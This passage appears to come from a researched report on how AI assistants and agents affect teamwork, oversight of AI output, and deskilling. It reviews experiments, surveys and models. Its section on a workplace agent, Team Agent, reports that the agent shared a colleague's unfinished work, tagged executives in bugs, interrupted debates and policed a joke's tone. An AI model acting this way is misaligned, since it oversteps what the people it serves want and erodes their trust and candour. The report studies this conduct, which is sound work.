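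The ideas chosen with AI were still better on average, because the AI had improved all five. A company might therefore do best to generate ideas with an AI and then have two people choose without it, but the experiment did not test that arrangement.

### Does matching a pair make the AI a teammate?

The name "cybernetic teammate" is based largely on the finding that one person with an AI did as well as two people. The AI could therefore substitute for a partner's contribution, but a tool can replace a person's work without working as a person does. One bookkeeper with a spreadsheet may keep up with two who use paper ledgers, but that doesn't make the spreadsheet a colleague. The chat tool answered when someone typed and did not take on a share of the project or start work unasked, so the assistant label fits it better.

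The experiment also had no condition in which the AI worked alone, so it shows augmentation but cannot show synergy. Many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals, and the AI might have done nearly as well alone.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues try to separate how much the AI helps with individual work from how much it substitutes for a partner. The AI raised quality by 0.37 standard deviations for individuals and 0.15 for pairs. They treat the 0.15 as help that anyone would get, and attribute the rest of the individual gain, about 60 per cent of it, to the AI doing what a partner would have done. They call this estimate indicative. Diminishing returns could produce the same numbers, because any kind of help may improve a weak proposal more than a good one.

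The case also rests on how participants felt. They rated their enthusiasm, energy and excitement before and after the task, and these rose more with the AI than with a human partner. Anxiety, frustration and distress also fell by about 0.23 standard deviations among people with AI. But these feelings were about a day's work, and a person can enjoy a new tool without feeling any companionship with it. The staff had also signed up to learn about generative AI, so those who spent the day without it had a reason to lose enthusiasm.

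The human partners were mostly strangers who met on a video call for one day. Colleagues who have worked together for years know each other's strengths and can criticize an idea without first showing that they mean well. The 0.24 improvement measures the benefit of working with a new acquaintance from another department, and an established partner could help more. The experiment therefore gives companies little reason to break up teams that already work well.

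### Making advertisements with an agent

The AI in the next experiment could act without waiting for a request. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, gave 2,234 people in the United States 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Of these, 1,258 worked with an AI agent and 976 with another person. Every team had a chat window and a shared workspace. Every ten seconds, software prompted the agent, which ran on GPT-4o, to send a message, edit the text, choose or generate an image, or wait. The agent could do everything a human partner could except submit an advertisement.

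The researchers did not tell participants until the end whether their partner was a person or an AI. Of those with an AI agent, 94.5 per cent recognised it as an AI, but only 57.4 per cent of those with a human partner correctly believed they were working with a person.

People working with an agent made about 5.8 advertisements each, 50 per cent more than the 3.9 made by people working with another person. A human pair made about 7.7 in total, so replacing one member with an agent reduced the team's output by a quarter while halving the number of workers. Part of the difference may come from the procedure, since both members of a human pair had to confirm each advertisement, whereas a person with an agent could submit it immediately. Nobody worked without a partner, so the experiment did not measure how many advertisements people would have made alone.

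People who worked with the agent moved, in effect, from writing advertisements to directing the agent's writing. They sent it 56 per cent more messages than people sent to a human partner, according to the October 2026 version of the paper. The United Nations University reported a figure of 137 per cent from an early version. A larger share of the messages dealt with the task, for example by giving instructions or making plans, and a smaller share built rapport. People also made 73 per cent fewer edits to the text themselves.

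A separate group of 1,168 people rated the advertisements on seven-point scales. The text was 0.32 points better when people worked with an agent, but the images were 0.14 points worse, and raters were equally likely to say they would click on either kind of advertisement. Advertisements made with agents also had more similar text. Dell'Acqua and colleagues likewise found that proposals written with AI were more similar in content. This may not matter to a company that wants one good advertisement, but a company that wants a wide choice loses variety, which average quality does not measure.

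Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social media platform X, where users saw them 4.9 million times. Overall, the advertisements made with agents did not differ detectably from the others in click rate, cost per click or time users spent reading the report. Advertisements with better-rated text did attract slightly more clicks, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate that working with an agent raised the click rate by about 1 per cent through better text. The average click rate was 0.14 per cent, so the estimated gain is roughly one extra click for every 70,000 times an advertisement appeared.

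Rapport seemed to matter more between people. Human pairs who sent a larger share of social messages made more advertisements, while people who sent their agent more social messages produced lower-rated ones. In the abstract, the researchers present task focus as a cause of better work with AI, but they did not assign anyone a way of talking. People with more experience of AI may include less small talk in their instructions and also get better results for other reasons. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat friendly talk between colleagues as wasted time that an AI can save.

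### Matching the agent's personality to the person

In the same experiment, Ju and Aral (2025) looked for good and bad matches among 25 combinations of human and AI personality traits (*Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*). Before the task, participants completed a ten-question survey on the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers randomly instructed each AI agent to show a high or low level of each trait.

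The three largest effects were all harmful. Extraverted people made advertisements that were 0.39 standard deviations worse with a conscientious agent. Conscientious people did worse with an agreeable agent (0.29), and neurotic people did worse with a conscientious one (0.26). These figures compare people at opposite ends of each trait scale, so the effect would be smaller for a more typical person. Some pairings helped. For example, extraverted people wrote better text with an extraverted agent. But neither similar nor contrasting personalities were reliably better.

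This makes the results hard to use. A manager could not have predicted the bad matches, which may change with a different model or task. The instructions also altered the agents' writing only slightly, by 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations on the researchers' measures, so the larger effects on quality are surprising and need replication. No match had a significant effect on participants' ratings of teamwork. The experiment also did not compare people given a well-matched agent with people given a standard one, although the paper's title implies an improvement.

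### Two students and an AI

Ju and Aral's human participants each had one partner. In a group with several people, an AI can also affect how they treat one another. Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, tested this in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026), which SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes in detail.

The researchers gave 33 groups of undergraduates about eighteen minutes to discuss by text chat whether to send a rescue team to a climber stranded near a summit as a storm approached. Midway through, the groups learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings and had not registered a route. Seventeen groups had three students, and the other sixteen had two students and an AI with the persona of a peer called Clever Lamarr. The researchers instructed the AI to avoid the usual service language of a chatbot.

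The AI talked the most in all sixteen groups it joined. Its messages contained less new information than the students' and less content per turn. The students still took up its contributions about as much as they took up each other's.

The researchers used software to measure how closely each message related to earlier ones. Students in groups with an AI scored 0.065 for responding to their teammates, compared with 0.098 in all-student groups. Their own contributions also drew less response (0.068 compared with 0.099). They felt that influence was less evenly shared, and they reported a weaker sense of belonging (4.58 compared with 5.27), though the difference in belonging was borderline after correction for multiple tests. Students also felt less valued in groups where the AI took up more of the conversation (a correlation of −0.52 across sixteen groups).

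Students working with the AI had only one classmate to respond to, instead of the two in an all-human group, and this may explain some of the difference. How much the AI wrote may also have mattered more than the fact that it was an AI. A third student who dominated the chat while adding little might have had the same effect. To separate these explanations, researchers would need groups of two students without an AI, and groups with an AI that wrote no more than its share.

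Nixon and colleagues conclude that the social cost appeared immediately, because they found no sign that the gap grew during the discussion. They may be right, but 33 groups and eighteen minutes are weak evidence against a gradual change. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) offers some support for the general pattern. In that study, an AI pilot spoke more often and for longer than its human crewmates, yet crews with the AI communicated less overall than all-human crews. The researchers suggest that communicating less may have contributed to the mixed crews' poorer performance.

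A follow-up from the Irvine group shows why one session may not be enough. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) placed an agent called Alex Ivy in 17 student teams for five weeks. In nine teams it challenged quick agreement with "what if" questions. In the other eight it encouraged quiet members to speak and acknowledged overlooked contributions. The software limited the agent to about 30 per cent of turns.

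Students rated the encouraging agent as less helpful in every session analysed, and some called it a "yes-man" or an "annoying cheerleader". But teams with this agent rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did at first, and higher by the end. Perhaps the encouragement gradually worked. The students may also have bonded over their irritation with the agent, since the teams that found it least helpful improved the most. The study had no teams without an agent, so it cannot show whether either version was better for collaboration than no agent.

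In their spoken reflections, these students also mentioned teammates and peers more often than students with the more useful agent did. If word choice is any guide, people may talk about an AI as part of the team without thinking it contributes much.

### An agent in the office chat

Employees have to keep working with the people who saw what an irritating AI did, whereas students in an experiment can forget it when the session ends. Qadri and colleagues asked users of Team Agent, the proactive workplace agent, what happened when it joined groups with established habits.

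Many of the problems concerned unwritten rules. Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as current, so it cited old notes as settled policy and marked differences between successive drafts as errors. Developers on one team arrived in the morning to many notifications about its comments and lost working time dealing with them. The agent turned casual brainstorming into documents that nobody opened. It also tagged a vice-president in 16 software bugs, apparently without recognising that senior executives do not normally fix them.

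Team Agent made a different kind of mistake when it posted a link to an employee's unfinished poster. The employee had told colleagues that the poster was going well and that they would see it soon. Team Agent had permission to open the file, and the team had permission to see the folder, but a human colleague would probably have understood that the employee wanted to wait. The developers had already stopped Team Agent from using private conversations in group chats. This protected confidences, but some users found Team Agent less useful because they could not give it background privately, as they would a project manager.

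Users were more sharply divided over Team Agent's attempts to manage people. They appreciated it when the agent suggested turning a long exchange into a meeting, or asked two people dominating a 1,500-person channel to move to a side thread. But it also interrupted lively debates to offer mediation, and its meeting proposals put colleagues in the awkward position of declining to meet each other. It sent one employee a private message objecting to the tone of a sarcastic joke.

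When an engineering lead told Team Agent in front of the team to stop talking, it replied in a private message that it would prefer to receive such feedback privately. The lead was impressed and shared the message. A colleague concluded that "It has a feeling." Others disliked the friendly persona, and one user objected that a real personal assistant would not send emojis or try to maintain an employer's self-esteem. The persona therefore became a new source of disagreement and did not give the team a shared understanding of what Team Agent was.

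Team Agent also affected how people used the chat when it was not speaking to them. Several users felt watched, and one felt a need to be "super positive all the time" to avoid its complaints. Some moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to private channels without it. Another user described a bystander effect. When someone asked the group for help and Team Agent reacted first, colleagues assumed that somebody was dealing with the problem. The person then got no help from the agent or from colleagues, although an activity log would record a quick response.

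Users' trust in Team Agent depended on how it was introduced as well as on what it did. Those who saw it as their own team's experiment forgave many mistakes, while one who felt that management had imposed it resented its interruptions from the start. Several compared it to a new employee, who would begin with easy tasks and earn more freedom. One team took this approach by limiting it to low-risk work in its internal chat. But success at an easy task did not reliably predict what it could do next, because it could find an obscure bug and then misjudge a simple social situation. Skill at debugging may therefore be the wrong reason to give an agent more freedom.

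We can learn from the interviews how these problems arise, but not how common they are. Qadri and colleagues deliberately chose people with both good and bad opinions of Team Agent, and eight of the 17 had used it for a month or less. The interviewers had not helped to develop it, though they worked for the same company and wrote the paper with Team Agent's developers. One user thought that their team had used the chat less since Team Agent joined. Counting the messages people sent each other before and after it joined would test this, but the researchers don't report doing so.

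Team Agent also did useful work. It found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, and the technical lead who had asked for an example then approved it. It also found a bug in a way that one user thought no human would have tried. Both successes came from searching more material than a busy person would.

### Replacing a colleague or joining several

The gains in output are clearest where an AI replaces a human partner. Procter & Gamble employees working alone with an AI matched pairs working without one, and people making advertisements with an AI each produced more than people in human pairs. The social drawbacks appear where an AI joins people who still need to work with each other. The studies do not contradict one another, because they cover different situations, but an employer cannot assume that adding an agent to such a team will bring the same gains.

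People's limited attention may explain much of the second group of findings, since an AI can produce messages almost effortlessly. Each message the students read from Clever Lamarr took time they could have spent responding to each other. In the office, a reaction from Team Agent could take the place of a colleague's offer of help. If this is right, an agent that speaks less should do less harm, whatever its name or persona. The Irvine results fit this explanation but do not establish it, because the researchers did not vary how much the AI talked.

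Measures of output can easily miss these harms. If the charity's finance committee added an agent to its chat, the budget might be ready sooner and contain fewer mistakes. But the caseworker who used to raise problems there might stop, and the committee would notice only when it approved a budget that left out something the caseworker knew.

A team may not need an AI that acts unprompted to get these gains. The Procter & Gamble staff got theirs from a chat tool that responded only when they typed, so it could not interrupt a debate or answer a request meant for a colleague. A team could start with an AI that responds only when asked, then let it begin certain tasks on its own, such as searching for lost documents, where an unwanted result is easy to ignore. None of these studies compared the two approaches in the same established team, so the value of letting an AI act first is unknown.

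## Does calling an AI a colleague change how carefully people check its work?

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31 per cent said their organisation's leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 per cent said their company lists AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart.

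The paper illustrates the practice with an imaginary agent called Heath Ledger, which handles a finance department's invoices. Heath Ledger has a job title, a place on the workflow chart and monthly performance reviews. It matches each invoice to a purchase order, drafts a memo recommending approval or rejection, and can schedule routine invoices for payment. A human manager must sign off before any money leaves the company, so the manager's part of the job is mostly checking the agent's work.

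The 23 per cent figure cannot be generalised to all companies, because the managers came from a commercial network of experts and those who reported agents on a chart were more likely to work for very large firms. Some managers may also have agreed too readily with survey questions. Those who reported agents on a chart were about twice as likely as the others to say that their organisation presents AI as a teammate (51 per cent against 24), but also twice as likely to say that it discourages the use of AI (18 per cent against 9). A large firm can send conflicting messages, but agreeing too readily would produce the same pattern.

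Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, who include most of Wiles's team, write that leaders use the label because they expect it to make the technology feel less foreign to staff, or to show investors and customers that the company is ambitious about AI. Wiles and colleagues found no sign in their experiment that the label wins staff over. Managers who read about an "AI employee" were no keener to adopt AI than those who read about an "AI tool", although about 90 per cent were already keen, which left little room for improvement.

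Others recommend treating agents like employees in more practical ways. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, wants companies to give agents defined roles, clear limits and regular evaluations, and to keep people responsible for oversight. Telang, Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *To Scale AI Agents Successfully, Think of Them Like Team Members*, similarly recommend giving each agent a defined identity and limited authority. A company could do most of this without calling the agent a colleague.

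### When checking is worth the effort

A simple rule shows how a label could affect checking. Suppose a manager has received a draft and must decide whether to check it before signing. Let

- p be the chance that the draft contains an error,
- d be the chance that checking finds it,
- L be the loss the manager would personally bear if the error got through, and
- c be the cost of checking, in time and effort.

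A manager who considered only their own costs and benefits would check if

p·d·L > c

The charity's treasurer can serve as an example again, with invented figures. The draft budget has a 20 per cent chance of containing a serious error. Checking would find such an error half the time and would take two hours, which the treasurer values at £60. If the error got through, the embarrassment and extra work would be as bad for the treasurer as losing £1,000. Checking is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.5 × £1,000 = £100 to the treasurer, who checks because this is more than £60.

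Suppose the charity starts calling the assistant its "budget officer", and the treasurer comes to feel that the assistant would bear half the blame for an error. L drops to £500, so checking is worth only £50 to the treasurer. That is less than the £60 of time it takes, so the treasurer stops checking, even though the draft is as likely to be wrong as before. If an uncaught error costs the charity £5,000, the charity has lost a check worth £500 to it.

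The treasurer may also be mistaken about L, because the committee can still dismiss the treasurer over a bad budget. Perceived accountability (who people feel is answerable) has shifted without changing enforceable accountability (who can be sanctioned or held liable). Wiles and colleagues call this gap an "accountability wedge".

In the example, the treasurer keeps checking unless L falls below £600, so a small shift of blame would make no difference. In a large company, a small shift would stop only the people for whom checking was barely worthwhile. A label could also affect p. Someone who assumes that the organisation would not appoint a bad budget officer may expect fewer errors, and if the treasurer's estimate of p fell from 20 to 10 per cent, the treasurer would stop checking even with L at £1,000. Reduced checking alone is therefore not enough to show whether people feel less responsible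 or expect better work.

Experiments support the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its rewards. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how easily people could use the AI's explanation to check its answer, and how much they could earn for being right.

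### Why a sensible worker might not check

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, develop similar reasoning into a formal model. A worker chooses whether to hand a task to an AI and how much effort, s, to spend checking the result. The net value of checking to the worker is

(1 − p_a)·((b + ℓ)·p_w − C_w)·φ(s) − C_v(s)

The AI is right with probability p_a, so 1 − p_a corresponds to p. A worker who puts in effort s detects an error with probability φ(s), which corresponds to d, at a cost of C_v(s), which corresponds to c. The middle term breaks L into its parts. A worker who finds an error redoes the task at a cost of C_w and succeeds with probability p_w. Success brings the benefit b and avoids the loss ℓ.

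Each additional minute of checking finds fewer new errors and takes more effort, so the worker stops when another minute is no longer worthwhile. For someone who is bad at spotting errors, even the first minute may not be worthwhile. Depending on their skills, workers in the model do the task themselves, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. A small change in ability or circumstances can abruptly move a worker from one of these options to another.

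Huang and colleagues' example values show how an organisation can lose from this. The worker gets the task right 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent. Success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the organisation. Suppose that the effort of doing the task reduces the worker's payoff by 3 units, and the organisation's by 30 per cent of that, or 0.9 units. Suppose also that the worker is too poor a checker for checking the AI's work to be worthwhile. Delegating then lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, so the worker loses 1.4 units but saves 3, while the organisation loses 2.6 and saves only 0.9. Delegating is therefore a sensible choice for the worker, who gains 1.6 units overall, but it leaves the organisation 1.7 units worse off.

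A more accurate AI can even increase the harm. Suppose another poor checker loses only 1 unit by doing the task. When the AI is right 65 per cent of the time, they do the task themselves, because they would lose 1.4 units by delegating it. If the AI improves to 70 per cent, they would lose only 0.7 units by delegating, so they hand over the task and the organisation loses 1 unit overall. This loss would disappear once the AI became as accurate as the worker, so the problem arises on tasks where the AI is accurate enough for the worker to delegate but still less accurate than the worker.

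*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a simpler assumption. A worker who saves effort by delegating will delegate even when it harms the organisation, if the harm is smaller than the effort saved.

Huang and colleagues applied their model to one clinician reading 38 patients' chest X-rays to show how it could use real data. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases. With the AI, the clinician did so in 15 cases and took about a third less time. The AI's own readings fully matched the experts' in 14 cases. The two-case difference between the clinician's results could easily be chance. Using the model, the researchers estimated that the clinician detected only about 9 per cent of the AI's errors. They do not treat this example as a test of the model.

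People may stop checking an AI's work simply because checking takes time, whatever the AI is called. The newsletter Confluence (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 office workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia by Glean, which sells AI software for workplaces. The workers reported spending 6.4 hours a week making AI output usable, which includes verifying it and correcting mistakes. Among those who used AI, 69 per cent admitted to passing on work they could not stand behind, a category that ranges from work they could not explain to work they believed was wrong.

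### Automation bias and a robot inspector

In the 1990s, psychologists including Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier used the term automation bias for people's tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of finding and weighing the evidence themselves. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid and some without. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it failed to report, while students with only the instruments noticed 97 per cent of the same events. When the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time. The aid was plain equipment, so people can rely too much on a machine without thinking of it as a colleague.

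People may also miss errors because of social loafing, a tendency seen in human teams to put less effort into a task when it is shared. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean Back or Lean In?*, tested whether this happens when people work with a robot. They asked 42 people to search images of circuit boards for defects, and told half of them that a robot had already inspected the boards. Of the five defects the robot missed, people working after it found 3.3 on average, while people working alone found 4.2.

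Both groups took their time, looked over almost the whole of each board and said they had tried hard. But the people working with the robot seem to have been less than fully attentive without realising it. In terms of the checking rule, they still put in the effort c, but d had fallen, and a manager who monitored how long inspectors spent on each board would not have noticed the problem.

This experiment cannot separate loafing in a team from ordinary automation bias. The robot group had a partner, but they also knew that most defects had already been caught, so they had good reason to expect fewer remaining. To isolate the effect of having a colleague, researchers need to show everyone the same work and change only what they say about where it came from.

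### The same documents from a tool, an AI employee or a person

Wiles and colleagues did this with managers from their survey. About a week after the survey, 857 of the 1,261 returned for the experiment. After excluding 44 who failed an attention check, the researchers had 813. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors (job descriptions for HR managers, budgets for finance managers). The researchers randomly told them that the drafts came from an AI tool they had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3 who reported to them, or a human employee called Alex who reported to them.

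The main measure of accuracy, F1, combines the share of a manager's flags that marked real errors (precision) with the share of the errors that the manager flagged (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both shares are high, so a manager could not score well by flagging everything.

Managers then chose whether to ask someone else to review the documents. When asking carried no penalty, nearly all of them did, so the researchers also offered a version with reward tickets at stake. A manager who asked for a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors, but lost three if they had caught more. Finally, each manager divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, the organisation's leaders and others.

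Across all managers, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The average change in accuracy was close to zero, and a fall of more than about 0.04 is unlikely. The results differed among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on a chart. The table shows how each result changed when the drafts came from ALEX-3 instead of an AI tool.

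| Outcome | All managers | No AI agents on a chart | AI agents on a chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | −0.004 | +0.015 | −0.069, from 0.44 |
| Asked for a review with tickets at stake | +3 points | −3 points | +22 points, from 50% |
| Accountability assigned to themselves | −2 points | +1 point | −9 points, from 51 |
| Accountability assigned to the AI | +3 points | +2 points | +8 points, from 19 |

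In companies with AI agents on the organisation chart, the share of errors that managers caught fell from 37 per cent to about 30 per cent. The word "employee" alone does not seem to explain this. When these managers thought the human Alex had written the drafts, they were about 5 points more accurate than with the AI tool, asked for fewer reviews and took more responsibility themselves, though these estimates are also imprecise.

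Wiles attributes the result to a change in who people think made the mistake. In Human Resources Director's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, she says that people who find an error in a spreadsheet think they made it, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might start to think Steve made it. A manager the researchers interviewed described this happening with an AI agent called Kevin. According to Krass in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, when errors occurred, people at that company asked why Kevin had made a mistake.

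The increase in requests for review is harder to interpret. Wiles describes these managers as "kicking it down the road", and Kropp describes them as passing the buck. But under the ticket rules, managers who had caught fewer than half the errors were right to ask for help, and most had caught fewer than half. In companies with agents on a chart, managers reviewing ALEX-3's work were about 17 percentage points more likely to make the correct choice about whether to ask. They may have known that they had not checked well. Their companies would still have to pay for a second reviewer, but an extra review is much safer than confidently approving a document full of errors.

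### How reliable is the result for companies with AI on the chart?

The subgroup was small. The paper does not give its size, but 23 per cent of 813 is about 190 managers, or roughly 60 for each of the three supposed authors. The paper's graphs show 90 per cent confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95 per cent ones and make the effects look more certain.

The published standard errors allow a stricter comparison between managers with and without agents on a chart. The label's effect on accuracy differed between the two groups by 0.084, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.01 to 0.16. The difference was 25 points for requests for review, with an interval from 8 to 42. It was 10 points for the accountability that managers assigned to themselves, but that interval just includes zero. The evidence is strongest for requests for review, weaker for accuracy and weakest for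 the shift in responsibility that is supposed to explain the other two.

It also matters whether the researchers planned this comparison before seeing the data, because a team that tries enough ways of dividing a sample will eventually find an effect by chance. The public part of the study's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the outcomes and the three characteristics used to balance the groups, but does not mention organisational charts. The full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes this comparison. Managers answered the question about charts before the experiment, so the label they saw later could not have influenced their answers.

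Wiles and colleagues also divided the managers by how often they used AI, whether they worked in technology and the size of their firm. None of these splits reproduced the whole pattern, so charts are less likely to be merely a proxy for firm size or enthusiasm about AI. But the split by size raises a problem for the explanation, because it suggests that people can shift blame to an AI without checking its work less carefully. In firms with up to 1,000 employees, the "AI employee" label clearly raised the accountability that managers assigned to the AI, by 5.5 points, but their accuracy did not fall.

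The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the AI, while those in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. Managers could reasonably expect fewer errors from a system that has lasted six months, which would lower p in the checking rule instead of L. The human Alex had also been on the team for six months, and managers reviewed that work no less carefully, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But people may judge a new colleague and new software differently.

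Some features of the experiment could have hidden a real effect. About a quarter of the managers in the tool group later gave the wrong answer when asked who had written the drafts, which would make any difference between the groups harder to detect. A 20-minute task with an imaginary employee is also a poor substitute for months of working with Heath Ledger. Wiles and colleagues argue that the label matters only where the organisation treats it as real, and the result fits this. A proper test would require a company to put agents on the organisation charts of some randomly chosen departments and not others.

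These figures come from the March 2026 version of the paper. A July version has a new subtitle, *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*. Human Resources Director, covering the July version, reports the same 16 per cent fall in error detection and says the label barely changed anything for most managers.

Many other accounts did not say that the effect applied only to managers with AI agents on a chart. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, wrote simply that people caught 18 per cent fewer errors when the work came from an AI employee, and Boston Consulting Group's summary of *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) did the same. The difference between 16 and 18 per cent may come from the choice of measure, since F1 fell by 16 per cent and the share of errors caught fell by about 19 per cent. Krass did report that the differences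 across the whole sample were statistically insignificant.

Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, wrote that people assigned an AI employee worried more about losing their jobs and had less trust in how their company would use AI. In the March paper, the experiment had no detectable effect on worries about job security. The paper's earlier survey did find both links, as correlations between managers' attitudes and how their leaders talked about AI. Leaders who call AI an employee may also be more likely to cut jobs, which would worry staff whatever their leaders called it.

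### The label people hear and the role they perceive

An employer can choose what to call an AI but can't decide how staff will see it, and *What's in a Name?* (2026), published in the journal *Human Factors*, studied both the label and the perception. It first asked 751 people in the United States who used AI at work at least weekly how far they saw it as a teammate, a support or a tool. Two experiments then used short written scenarios to compare the label "teammate" with "support" and with "tool".

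People credited an AI teammate with more of a mind, meaning more capacity to plan and act or to feel, than an AI in a less collaborative role. Workers who already saw their AI as a teammate were also more accepting of it, which in this study meant finding it useful and easy to use, intending to use it and trusting it. Presenting the AI as a teammate could raise acceptance by making people perceive more of a mind, but after adjusting for this, the study linked the label to lower acceptance on some measures. The researchers suggest that "support" may be a better word for today's systems.

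The adjustment needs caution because the label itself affected how much of a mind people perceived. Adjusting for something the experiment changed can create a misleading difference between groups that were alike at the start. The study also didn't measure how carefully people checked the AI's work. An employer might welcome higher acceptance, but the people who accept the AI's work most readily may also be more likely to miss its errors.

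Other studies also suggest that people can see an AI differently from how it is labelled. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues gave 217 people a scenario that introduced an AI as a tool or a teammate, and found that people did not necessarily see it in the role they had read about. In *Cracking the Case Together* (2026), people who perceived an AI as a teammate while solving a mystery felt more team cohesion and had more positive conversations with it. This was a correlation, so a good conversation may have made the AI seem like a teammate, rather than the reverse.

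### What gets people to check

Researchers have tested several ways to reduce overreliance, but not with managers who think of an AI as an employee. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared designs that showed the AI's advice and an explanation at once with designs that made people think first, by asking for their own answer, making them wait or showing the advice only on request. The designs that made people think first reduced overreliance, but people rated the most effective ones lowest. A company that chose its software by user satisfaction would probably reject those designs.

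Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. If the AI is very accurate, this extra disagreement can do more harm than good. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who answered before consulting the AI scored slightly lower than those who had it from the start.

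Another remedy is for the AI to express uncertainty. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. This complicates the advice to make AI sound less human, because the word "I" made the warning more effective. Expressions of doubt also help only if they appear mainly when the AI is likely to be wrong, because people can't tell which answers to check if the AI hedges all of them.

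In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people rejected more wrong answers from a neutral chatbot than from a warm one, which gives some support for plainer wording. But they may also have rejected more of the neutral chatbot's right answers, and they were no more likely to look anything up.

Wiles and colleagues recommend that every AI agent have a named human owner who answers for its work, that companies set minimum standards for reviewing high-stakes decisions, and that a second review supplement careful checking, not replace it. They did not test these recommendations. Naming an owner makes sense under the checking rule because it returns L to someone who can act on it. Before the first draft arrives, the charity could tell its treasurer that any error in the budget will count as the treasurer's own.

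Older research on automation offers partial support for this. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors of automation bias when told they would be accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In an earlier study of professional pilots, *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling pilots they were accountable made no difference, but those who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Naming someone as responsible for an AI's work may therefore achieve little if that person does not feel responsible or has too many agents to check.

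Companies could also pay people to check. In Huang and colleagues' model, rewarding visible checking leads more workers to check the work they delegate, but nobody has tested this prediction in a real workplace. The circuit-board experiment suggests that such rewards could miss poor checking, because the people working after the robot looked busy but still missed defects. They would have earned the full reward if it were based on time spent or boxes ticked. Employers could instead insert known errors into some drafts and reward people for finding them, much as airport security software inserts images of weapons into luggage X-rays to test screeners. This would also regularly show reviewers how much they miss.

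## What happens to people's own skill and judgement when they work with AI?

Naming someone as responsible for an AI's work, or paying them to check it, helps only if they can recognise its mistakes. In the checking rule, this ability partly determines d, the chance that checking finds an error. Working with an AI may change d over time.

A treasurer who has drafted a charity's budgets for twenty years may get out of practice once an AI does the drafting, which researchers call deskilling. A treasurer who starts after the AI is in place may never learn to draft a budget. Either may also come to accept the AI's errors. If the AI underestimates the heating bill every year, the low figure may start to look normal.

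These problems need different remedies. Someone who has lost a skill can practise it again, but someone who never had it needs teaching, and the colleagues who teach them may have lost it too. Errors that people have absorbed from the AI are the hardest for a checker to catch. Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's can protect them from its mistakes, but not if earlier work with the AI has changed what they would answer. Averaging the two answers also helps less once the person shares the AI's mistakes.

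### Endoscopists working without their AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021. The clinics were in a trial in which the AI was on some days and off others, so their doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these AI-free colonoscopies with those from the three months before the clinics introduced AI.

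Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, on days without the AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age, sex and symptoms. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

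The researchers did not randomly assign clinics to use the AI and had no comparison group without it, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with and without it. Busier doctors may have looked less thoroughly, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took.

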